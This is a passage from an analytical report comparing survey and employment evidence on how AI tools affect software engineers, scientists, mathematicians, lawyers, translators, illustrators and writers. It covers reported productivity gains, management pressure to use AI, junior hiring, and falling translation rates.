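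Engineers may also be tired from the extra checking. In research by Harness, reported in IT Pro's *AI might help speed up software development*, 81% of developers said they spent more time reviewing code, and Harness links the added work to burnout. Harness sells software for testing and releasing code, so it benefits if companies see checking as the problem.

### What engineers feel they have lost and gained

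Engineers who feel worse off tend to say they no longer understand their work or feel that it is theirs. One of Segal and Rachitsky's respondents wrote, "I don't fully understand what I merge." Another missed the pleasure of working something out and of discussing ideas with people instead of machines. When Segal and Rachitsky asked how AI had changed respondents' view of themselves as professionals, 14% chose "destabilized", defined in the questionnaire as being less sure "what's really mine".

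Vella and Blincoe's respondents also rated their flow, or deep concentration, slightly lower after six months, though the change could have been chance. A respondent to Segal and Rachitsky's survey gave a different reason for tiredness, saying that repetitive tasks used to be a rest and that nobody can do eight hours a day of only creative or strategic work.

Other people are enjoying the work more than they have in years. Nearly half of the same respondents (49%) felt "amplified", meaning they could do more and do it better. A senior product manager described both the most fun and the most uncertainty of their career as a builder. Duca, the tax software founder, also has mixed feelings.

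AI also lets some people take on projects that once needed a team. One of Newport's readers runs several products by himself with agents. Stack Overflow reports that the share of respondents who work in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year, and suggests that agents are helping people to set up on their own. But the share who call themselves freelance or self-employed hardly changed, so part of the jump may come from freelancers answering the company-size question differently.

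AI has also brought some managers back to writing code, including at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output. They may not add much code, but those who missed programming may care more about being able to do it again.

People who feel amplified are much more optimistic about their careers than those who feel diminished. The gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, the largest in Segal and Rachitsky's data, and they take it as a sign that AI is splitting the workforce in two. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who expects to lose their job is likely to feel less valuable whatever tools they use. The split is also less clear-cut than that, since 77% of respondents picked at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI.

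### Using AI to please managers

Some engineers now use AI mainly because their managers want them to. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) describes an Adaptavist survey of 1,000 developers, half of whom used AI chiefly to show managers that they were adopting it. In the same survey, 52% used AI more than they needed to, 47% felt that their employer judged them on how much they used it rather than on the quality of their work, and 58% said AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance. Another 37% feared losing their job if they didn't use it.

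Employer pressure to use AI seems to hurt morale in itself. Among developers who felt that their employer was forcing AI on them, 61% reported more anxiety about their careers, compared with 54% of all respondents. Overall, 40% of respondents and 52% of women said AI made software development less enjoyable. Given the choice, 41% would remove AI agents from the workforce and 33% would rid the world of AI.

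Those last answers are much harsher than anything in Stack Overflow's survey, where 22% of respondents had an unfavourable view of AI. It is easy to express a wish when you don't have to give anything up for it, and the survey was about pressure, which may have put people in a complaining mood.

Adaptavist is a consultancy that sells tools and advice to software teams, and its conclusion that companies should stop counting AI use and improve conditions for developers suits that business. Its earlier survey was much more positive, with 87% of 240 British and American developers saying they saved time with AI and 71% saying it made them better at their job (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI vibe coding boosts output but strains oversight*). Both results can be true, since a tool can save time on the tasks it suits while an employer insists on using it for the rest. The surveys asked different questions of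 different samples, so it is impossible to tell whether developers' mood worsened between June and autumn.

Some companies added to the pressure by ranking their staff. AI providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and "tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible to look productive. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, one Meta employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics" that tracked more than 85,000 colleagues and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days they used 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Some people left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

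The ranking closed two days after news of it broke. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had made the decision alone. But its head of personnel had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, so even an unofficial ranking could seem to matter for their careers.

Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Fortune. Amazon and Meta soon dropped their internal tracking, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Fortune also reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, describes engineers at Microsoft and Salesforce wasting tokens in the same way. These are large companies with money to waste, and several have invested heavily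 in AI, so their behaviour may be unusual.

### How the pressure distorts reported gains

Usage targets make the evidence on AI's benefits less reliable. An engineer who has an agent summarise files nobody will read still counts as a daily user, so adoption figures partly measure compliance with the targets. Targets also make it risky for engineers to admit that the tool isn't helping. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that workers in general exaggerate how much AI has helped them and use it even when it slows them down.

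A modest amount of exaggeration can change a survey's result. Suppose AI makes everyone on a team 20% more productive. If half the team reports this accurately and the other half, worried about its next review, reports 50%, the average answer is 35%. In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, developers sincerely but wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. Both errors raise the average answer, and researchers can't separate them using a questionnaire.

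The bias is probably worst when an employer runs the survey and knows who gave each answer, as Anthropic did in August 2025. People answering Stack Overflow's or METR's surveys have less reason to impress a manager. Some anonymous respondents may even understate how much AI helps because they are angry about a usage target.

Targets for AI use can also reduce the productivity gain. Developers in METR's trial were fairly good at telling which tasks AI would help with most, even though they misjudged the size of the gain. An engineer who has to reach a quota can't use that judgement, and may give an agent a ten-minute fix that would have been quicker to do by hand.

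Records of work are harder to exaggerate than questionnaire answers, but people can change how they work to raise any number their employer rewards. He and colleagues found few signs of this after the order to double pull requests, though that order at least concerned finished code. A token count measures only what the company spends on AI, so an engineer can raise it without producing anything.

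### What engineers expect

Relatively few developers think that AI is about to take their present job. In 2025, 15% told Stack Overflow that AI was a threat to it, 21% weren't sure and 64% said it wasn't, down from 68% the year before. (A later Stack Overflow article reports a rise from 58% to 64%, but it appears to compare students in 2024 with all respondents in 2025.)

Segal and Rachitsky's respondents worried more about what their jobs would become than about losing them to AI. While 22% feared losing their job to AI, 51% feared that their employers would expect more work for the same pay, and 46% feared an unsustainable pace. About 41% were at least moderately worried about being laid off. People who said AI was taking over parts of their job were about as worried about layoffs as everyone else (the correlation was 0.05), so most of the worried respondents seem to expect layoffs for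 other reasons.

Engineers are more pessimistic about the longer term. In the Devographics survey, 26% thought it likely that they would be forced to change careers within five years. Woollacott's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* (2026) reports that three in ten developers in Adaptavist's autumn survey, which covered Britain, the United States, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, thought AI was already harming their career progression. They mentioned fewer chances to learn by doing and pressure on people in mid-career.

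Junior engineers aren't clearly more anxious than senior ones. In the same survey, 52% of early-career developers, 54% of those in mid-career and 57% of the most experienced said AI had increased their career anxiety. Segal and Rachitsky found that early-career staff felt the most destabilised by AI but were also among the more optimistic about their careers. They may be optimistic because they expect to adapt, or because they haven't yet seen how hard the job market is.

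More senior people are less hopeful about junior engineers' prospects than the juniors themselves are. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 53% of respondents would discourage a newcomer from a career in their role, including a third of those who were optimistic about their own future. In LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2025* (2025), a survey by a publisher for engineering leaders, 54% of respondents expected companies to hire fewer junior engineers.

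*AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of IT professionals surveyed by DevITJobs in Europe still thought learning to program was worthwhile, even though juniors were under pressure. That figure may be high, because DevITJobs runs job boards that need a supply of programmers, and people who have already learned to code have reason to think the effort was worth it. Engineers are also hedging. Of those learning something new in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 79% wanted to improve their AI skills and 52% were still learning new coding skills.

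### What employment data show

Employment data support the concern about young people, but they don't show that AI is simply replacing them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. The figure is relative, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs, and the gap would also widen if employment in less exposed jobs grew.

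Software development is among the most exposed jobs, but the 19% covers other occupations too. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the same three researchers looked at software developers separately, using payroll records from the American company ADP. By July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak, while employment of more experienced workers in the most exposed jobs had held steady or grown. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* found a similar divide in hiring.

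In France, too, companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). The bank found no fall in total headcount, but a cut in beginner hiring can have little effect on headcount. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, and each year ten leave and it hires ten, half of them beginners. If it hires three beginners instead of five, it ends the year with 98 engineers. Beginners have lost two-fifths of their openings, but the change would hardly register in national statistics.

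Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could be the cause instead, because a company that wants to save money can stop recruiting beginners more easily than it can dismiss experienced staff.

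The effect of AI on jobs is especially hard to isolate in software because of the timing. Employment of young developers peaked in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, but technology companies were then also ending a hiring boom and interest rates were rising. The software industry had hired heavily during the boom and was among the first to adopt AI, so its juniors would be expected to suffer most whether the cause was AI or these economic changes. The tools of early 2023 could do little of a junior engineer's job unaided, so AI probably did not cause the first part of the decline by replacing people. It is a more plausible cause of losses since 2025, when agents began to finish the kind of small, well-defined tasks that teams used to give beginners.

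The better evidence that AI contributed to the job losses is the difference between age groups. If weaker demand for software were the whole explanation, experienced developers should have lost jobs too, though perhaps fewer. Evidence from firms that adopted AI is less clear, because Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers is imprecise and covers all ages, so it could miss a fall limited to juniors.

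AI could also reduce hiring before it can do the work, because managers who expect agents to replace junior engineers may stop recruiting them. Employment records would then show a real effect of AI, but one caused by managers' expectations. If those managers rely on their staff's reports of how much AI has helped, exaggerated reports could lead them to hire fewer beginners.

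## What do scientists, lawyers, doctors and other professionals report?

When researchers ask several professions the same questions, software developers report some of the largest gains from AI. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed workers in eleven occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Software developers and marketing professionals reported the most use of AI chatbots and the largest gains. Two years after ChatGPT launched, the records showed no effect on pay in any of the eleven occupations.

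### Eleven Danish occupations

Besides developers and marketers, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, HR professionals, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, office clerks and teachers. They chose jobs in which a chatbot could save time on at least one task. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 completed the survey each time. That is roughly one in five, compared with one in fifty of the people METR emailed for its survey of technical workers.

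Their partner, Statistics Denmark, can write to every Dane through a digital mailbox, so the sample did not depend on who visits a particular website. The researchers also randomly varied the reward for taking part to check whether people who were harder to persuade gave different answers, and the findings held up.

In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), workers reported saving an average of 3% of their time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Teachers reported smaller savings than developers and marketers.

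Employers made a large difference to how much workers used chatbots. Among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, supply a chatbot or offer training, 41% had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Among workers whose employers did all three, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. These differences remained after Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for workers' tasks and for the age, size and productivity of firms.

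People who used chatbots earned more than similar people in the same occupation who didn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged it and 4% if not, but monthly pay records show that this gap existed well before ChatGPT. From a one-off survey of pay and AI use, it would have been easy to attribute the gap to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the two groups' pay changed after November 2022, found no effect, and could rule out an average change of more than 2%. They also found no effect for daily users or for people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

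These results are consistent with the average self-report. If people turned a 3% time saving into 3% more output and employers passed on a third of it, pay would rise by 1%, which is too little for the study to detect. The results are harder to reconcile with the reports of people who said they saved more than an hour a day. An hour is an eighth of a working day, so if employers had passed on even a third of that gain, these people's pay should have risen by about 4%.

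Humlum and Vestergaard suggest several reasons why using chatbots didn't raise workers' pay. Employers may be reluctant to reward the use of tools they haven't endorsed. Workers may accept the same pay in return for easier or more interesting work. Workers may also overestimate how much chatbots help, as the developers in METR's trial did. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this is the whole explanation, because workers also say that chatbots have not noticeably changed their earnings.

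The records end in December 2024, before coding agents spread, so the study can't test the much larger gains that developers have reported since.

### New tasks and new jobs

Most Danish chatbot users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks, some of them entirely new, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. About 17% of users whose employer had an AI initiative had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8% of users whose employer had none.

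Drafting, generating ideas and analysing data with AI made up about 42% of the new AI-related tasks. Reviewing AI output or making sure that people used AI ethically and within the rules made up 35%, and fitting AI into the workplace made up 26%. People outside engineering therefore supervise AI too. Developers described giving their coding assistants feedback and examples from the project, and many teachers described trying to detect AI-written homework.

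One in ten teachers who had not used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly from monitoring their students' use of it. Asking people how much time AI saves them would not capture this extra work or the hours engineers spend fixing colleagues' careless AI code.

Danish workers who reported larger time savings were also more likely to report new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard connect this with METR's trial, and task substitution would produce this pattern. For example, someone who now drafts five versions of an advertisement instead of one may estimate their time savings from the hours all five would have taken by hand.

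Chatbot use was linked to one change in the official records: users were more likely to have switched occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. The link between chatbot use and switching was strongest for moves into IT support and office work, and absent for moves into teaching and accountancy, which require years of formal education.

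Chatbots may help people do jobs they lack the training for, much as agents help developers write in unfamiliar programming languages. But people who have just started a job also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, and the records aren't enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

Early-career employment has fallen in the Danish occupations most exposed to AI, as it has in the United States, but the study found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that firms using AI were replacing junior staff with it by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence against the idea that managers stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, since managers who have not yet adopted AI can expect that too.

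### Interviews with 1,250 professionals

Anthropic (2025) covered a wider range of jobs with a less representative sample. For the study, published in December 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. They were 1,000 people from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Anthropic recruited them on crowdwork platforms, where people do small paid tasks online, so they didn't necessarily use Claude but were probably more comfortable with digital tools than most workers.

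In the general group, 86% said AI saved them time, about the same as the 84% of engineers who told Vella and Blincoe that AI had improved their productivity. In any profession, most people who use AI seem to think it helps, so this share is a poor way to compare professions. The size of the gain would be more useful, but Anthropic's published results don't include it.

Pressure at work may distort the answers, with engineers exaggerating their use of AI in front of their employers and people in some other professions hiding it. Many developers in Adaptavist's survey used AI mainly to please their managers. In Anthropic's general group, 69% mentioned a social stigma against using AI at work. One fact-checker told nobody how they worked and stayed silent when a colleague said they hated AI.

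People may also describe their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly worked with them on a task and 35% that it mainly did the task for them. In Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks were done together and 49% were handed over. The records come from different people, who may also have reworked Claude's answers after the conversation ended, and this could explain some of the gap. But METR's trial found that people can misjudge what AI does for them, so some of the gap could well come from misjudgment.

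Nearly half of the interviewees (48%) had considered moving towards a job managing AI systems. A communications professional expected AI to take over most of the work, leaving them to prompt, train and quality-check the models. Engineers describe their new role in similar terms, though many already do this work.

### Scientists and the queue for experiments

Scientists report larger time savings than the Danish workers did. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. That average covers only people who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for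 all 637 would be lower.

Doing 47 hours' work in 40 hours is an uplift of about 1.18x. METR's median respondent claimed a speed uplift of 3x, but METR asked about the tasks people were doing at the time, whereas Codreanu and colleagues asked about the whole week.

Scientists spend some of the time they save with AI checking its output. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. It isn't clear whether they had already subtracted this time when they reported their savings. If they hadn't, someone who reported saving seven hours and spent a quarter of that time checking really saved about five and a quarter.

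Work is also piling up later in the research process. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved within the past two years to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection.

This resembles the queue for code review but is harder to clear. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up with its pull requests partly by letting AI review most of them, and an engineer can run a test on new code in minutes. To test a hypothesis about what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and try it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that these labs mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiment and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

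A backlog of ideas also does less harm than a backlog of code. A pull request that waits for weeks delays a feature customers want, and may no longer fit the project when someone reads it. An untested hypothesis can sit in a notebook without causing these problems. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a year, and AI lengthens its list of ideas from 20 to 40. The laboratory can now choose its ten from a longer list, which helps if it can tell good ideas from bad ones. Engineers say this kind of judgement also matters more in their work now that code is quick to produce.

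Codreanu and colleagues did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, but Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seem worth considering. In the same survey, most scientists said AI gave them better access to ideas from other fields, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If the extra ideas are mostly safe ones, the longer list is less valuable than its length suggests. Engineers have a similar problem when they use agents to build tools they would never have written by hand, but the scientists' problem is more expensive because each idea needs an experiment.

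The survey has weaknesses too. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists, ran it with the research group MIT FutureTech. They recruited people through online panels, which Hall notes may have brought in too many frequent users. The study did not measure how much research the 637 scientists finished, so the seven hours are entirely self-reported.

Other surveys found less enthusiasm. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey of researchers around the world in which 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had adequate training in the tools, and only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Aiken et al. think researchers adopt AI partly because science rewards speed and volume.

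Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, used OpenAI's records to analyse more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists often asked ChatGPT for proposals when they were exploring what to study, but when they were working on a particular research question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or judge it.

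The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. The survey answers might suggest more checking than this, but the chats don't show when a scientist looks up a reference or repeats a calculation elsewhere. In OpenAI's accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is unsurprising because they had signed up for the product.

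Scientists in Anthropic's 2025 interviews mostly did not use AI for the core of their research. They used it to review literature and to write and fix analysis code, but they also wanted it to propose hypotheses and design experiments. In 79% of the interviews, lack of trust was the main obstacle. A mathematician said that checking AI output took as long as doing the work. A microbiologist described growing a strain of bacteria in which each step began when the cells reached a certain colour. People have to see the colour to recognise it, and they seldom write it down. These interviews are a year old, and models have improved a great deal, but even a better model would need a specially built laboratory to detect the colour of the cells.

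### Mathematicians on solving and understanding

Mathematicians can check a proof by formal rules, without a laboratory, so mathematics should avoid the scientists' bottleneck. AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. Yet in September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were doing this. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, published their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on his blog.

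The medallists accept that AI can solve famous problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. If an AI company announces a solution and moves on to the next problem, that work may never happen. The medallists also worry about students, who develop their abilities by working on problems that AI can now answer for them.

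In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the mathematics site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians have already accepted computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

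The comparison works well for the length of proofs but less well for their origin. Each part of the classification had an author who understood it and could explain it to others. A proof from an AI model may have no such person until someone volunteers to learn it well enough to explain it. How much the medallists' objection matters therefore depends on whether mathematicians will do that work when the solution, and perhaps the credit, already belongs to someone else.

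Engineers face a milder version of this problem, because a feature that no one on the team understands can still be useful to customers until it breaks. If the medallists are right, a proof that nobody understands achieves little of what mathematics is for. The number of solved problems, like the number of lines of code, could then rise much faster than the value of the work.

Credit is also in dispute. The medallists complain that companies often announce AI's solutions too hastily to cite the earlier work behind them, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. Hall mentions accusations that AI companies have published results before the academics who were working towards them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematical research.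 Engineers have largely avoided this dispute because their rule covers responsibility rather than credit, and whoever submits the code answers for it. Authorship of a paper carries both, so it matters more whose ideas a proof relies on.

One way to find out how many mathematicians use AI is to count the papers that say so. The count is probably too low, because these statements are also self-reports, and authors who fear disapproval have a reason to leave them out. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University describes how, during one week in September, he checked every new paper in two branches of mathematics for an AI statement. He also set out to contact some authors and remind them of their duty to report their methods.

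A disclosure of AI use doesn't necessarily mean that AI did any mathematics. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and his own essay opens with one. He used a model to find facts and examples, recall words and help with the bibliography, and wrote the text himself. His essay belongs to a series that starts from the concern that AI makes papers easier to produce while they remain a lot of work to referee. Referees are usually unpaid volunteers, so mathematicians can't easily clear a backlog of papers by paying more reviewers, as a software company can.

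### Lawyers and doctors

Legal professionals took part in the Danish surveys, and chatbots affected their pay no more than anyone else's. Few Danish employers ban chatbots outright, but bans persist in some jobs that involve sensitive data or require high factual accuracy. Humlum and Vestergaard give legal work as an example of the second kind. Some of lawyers' new work is writing their organisations' rules for AI use. In Anthropic's interviews, some lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers who couldn't use AI at work expected that their employers would eventually allow it, and that they could then automate many of their tasks.

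Lawyers who do use AI can share engineers' fear of losing their skills. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. One of them, an Israeli lawyer, used AI to review contracts and save time, but asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" This resembles the paradox of supervision at Anthropic, since a lawyer who no longer reads contracts closely would be less able to catch AI's misreadings. This single account, from someone who already used Claude, doesn't show how many lawyers feel the same.

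Doctors were not among the eleven Danish occupations, so the study can't show whether time they save on, say, clinical notes turns into shorter hours or more patients. The nearest figures come from Codreanu and colleagues' survey, in which scientists in health and the life sciences spent the highest share of their saved time on checking, according to Gamble, because checking there can mean a laboratory test. Codreanu expects people to keep validating AI's output in the short and medium term even if models become very good, and gives clinical testing as an example. Doctors have similar reasons for caution, but a mistaken note does harm in different ways from a mistaken hypothesis, so the researchers' figures are a poor guide to clinics.

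### How the professions compare

Software engineers had an advantage over the other professions in the table because they had capable agents earlier and their work is unusually quick to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that research may be the next field for agents to transform after coding, which implies that engineers had them first. But part of the difference in reported gains probably comes from when people were asked and what they were asked, since the Danish answers are from late 2024 and METR's are from early 2026.

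| Profession | Reported gain | Measured effect | Where work now piles up | What people say they still contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 3x speed and 1.4x to 2x value among METR's technical workers | 23% more pull requests after firms adopted agents, with no significant rise in completed tasks | Code review | Deciding what to build and judging whether it works |
| Eleven Danish occupations | 3% of working time on average | No change in pay or hours above 2% | Checking AI output and fitting AI into the workplace | Overseeing AI output |
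| Teachers | Less than developers and marketers in the Danish survey | No significant effect on pay | Detecting homework written by AI | Lesson plans, for one educator who always writes their own |
| Scientists | Nearly seven hours a week, among those who save time | None for finished research | Untested hypotheses, experiments and checking | Research questions, experiments and unwritten knowledge |
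| Mathematicians | No figure | AI has solved major open problems | Refereeing papers and absorbing new proofs | Understanding, and passing it on to students |
| Lawyers | Faster contract review, in one lawyer's account | No significant effect on pay in Denmark | Rules for using AI | Close reading, which one lawyer fears losing |

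## What do translators, illustrators and freelance writers report?

Translators began correcting machine drafts instead of writing their own several years before engineers did, and they mostly report less work and lower pay. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, more than a third of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI. Their reports differ from engineers' partly because researchers have mostly asked translators what they have lost and engineers how much more they produce.

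### From translating to correcting

Translators used to translate an instruction manual sentence by sentence. Software stored finished sentences and offered them again when the same wording reappeared, and a colleague often revised the result. Neural machine translation arrived in 2016, and agencies (companies that take orders from clients and pass them to freelancers) now often run the manual through a machine first. The freelancer then checks each sentence of the machine's draft against the original and corrects it where needed. The industry calls this post-editing.

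Post-editing spread quickly. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* reports, from a yearly European survey, that the share of professional translation involving machines rose from more than 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and over half in 2025. In China, firms deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40% by machine translation with post-editing, according to the newspaper report *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026).

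Agencies mostly pay for post-editing by the word, at a lower rate than for translation. For *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 per word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. At those rates, a translator who earns €250 a day by translating 2,500 words would have to post-edit about 4,170 words to earn the same. In 81% of the Belgian cases, agencies also paid less for wording that their software had processed before.

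Translators paid by the word bear the risk of a bad draft. If half the sentences need rewriting, they do much of the work of translating for 60% of the fee. Most respondents who named a preferred payment method for post-editing therefore chose an hourly rate (59 of 81 in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland), but Belgian agencies rarely offered one.

In a survey by the agency GTS Translation, about half of the translators gave no discount for post-editing, arguing that it can take as long as translating. Those who did give one most often took off 10% to 30%. These are prices the translators reported themselves, while the Belgian figures show what agencies paid.

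### What it did to income

The most useful surveys come from professional bodies, or from researchers who reached translators through them.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors | January 2024 | 787 writers, illustrators and translators | 36% of translators had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income |
| Girletti and Lefer | June 2024 to January 2025 | 370 freelancers | 49% in Belgium and 27% in Switzerland were dissatisfied with their income |
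| ELIS Research | 2025 edition | 654 freelance language professionals, mostly in Europe | 53% questioned their future as freelancers, and 23% were considering stopping |
| Bowker and Rodrigues | November to December 2025 | Members of Quebec's translators' association, 175 of whom finished the survey | 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and 18% were undecided |

The Society of Authors has about 12,500 members, and those who had lost work had the most reason to reply to its survey. The society has campaigned for human translators since 2025, and Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that the survey was a major factor in the society's decision to start. Surveys of engineers tend to have the opposite bias, since many come from companies that sell AI tools.

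Translators also can't easily know why a client has stopped calling. In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) asked respondents whether they believed they had lost work or clients because of AI. Many said yes, but a noticeable share answered "not sure." Engineers have similar difficulty estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. Translators' reports about their fees deserve more trust, because they can check their invoices.

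Fees for ordinary translation have fallen less than translators' complaints suggest. Belgian agencies paid about €0.10 a word in both 2018 and 2024, though inflation reduced the real value of that rate. The average rate from direct clients (those who hire a translator without an agency) fell from €0.13 to €0.12. Girletti and Lefer also cite a 2024 European survey of 600 people in which about 70% said their rates had risen or held steady. Much of the gap between the complaints and these rates comes from a change in the mix of work. If a Belgian freelancer's agency work changes from all translation to half translation and half post-editing, the average fee falls 20%, from €0.10 to €0.08 a word, though neither rate has changed.

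In China, translation rates have fallen steeply. Four translators describe the drop in *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the business news site 虎嗅网. One of them, Anna, charged 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for high-end work in 2017. Rates are now commonly 150 to 200 yuan, and some offers are as low as 30 or 40. The article attributes the drop to the pandemic and foreign companies' withdrawal from China as well as to AI.

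### What it did to the appeal of the work

Translators are less hostile to AI than one might expect from the figures on lost work. In Quebec, 44% had mixed feelings about its use in their profession, over a quarter felt positive and just over a fifth felt negative. Job satisfaction was 64% in Belgium and 73% in Switzerland, and respondents most often said this was because they found translation fulfilling.

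That enjoyment seems to come more from translating than from correcting. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2022 French survey in which 57% refused post-editing because it was dull or badly paid. In a 2025 British survey they also cite, people who did more post-editing thought their pay less fair and the job a worse fit. Enthusiastic users of coding agents, by contrast, said they enjoyed working with them. All these surveys miss translators who have already left the profession, and ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) warns that its answers reflect the general mood of the market as well as the facts.

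Beginners have the most to lose. The Chinese translators say that newcomers used to gain experience on cheap, simple jobs, but these now pay too little to live on, and clients with better work hire only experienced people. Of the 48 Quebec respondents in a position to supervise trainees, nearly half were less willing to do so than before AI or no longer willing at all. Engineers have the same worry about beginners, but their evidence is mostly about hiring.

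### Illustrators and writers

Illustrators in the Society of Authors survey reported somewhat smaller losses than translators. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26% had lost work to generative AI and 37% said it had reduced their income. Only 12% had used it themselves, compared with 37% of translators, so illustrators were mostly losing work to other people's use of it. They also object to image generators that copy a personal style. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* describes how Chris Haughton, who illustrates children's books, got an image generator to produce a squirrel in his style.

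Writers mostly expected losses that had not yet happened. In the same survey, 65% of fiction writers and 57% of non-fiction writers thought AI would reduce their future income. In a later study of British novelists, the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% said they had already lost income to AI and 51% thought it likely to replace their work entirely. The 39% figure is better evidence than the 51% figure, because novelists have no special knowledge of what models will be able to do, but it still depends on novelists' guesses about why their sales or commissions fell.

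Some freelancers now earn money by repairing AI output. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites an 87% rise in listings for such work. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for this work, much as translators complain about pay for post-editing.

### Jobs and earnings on freelance platforms

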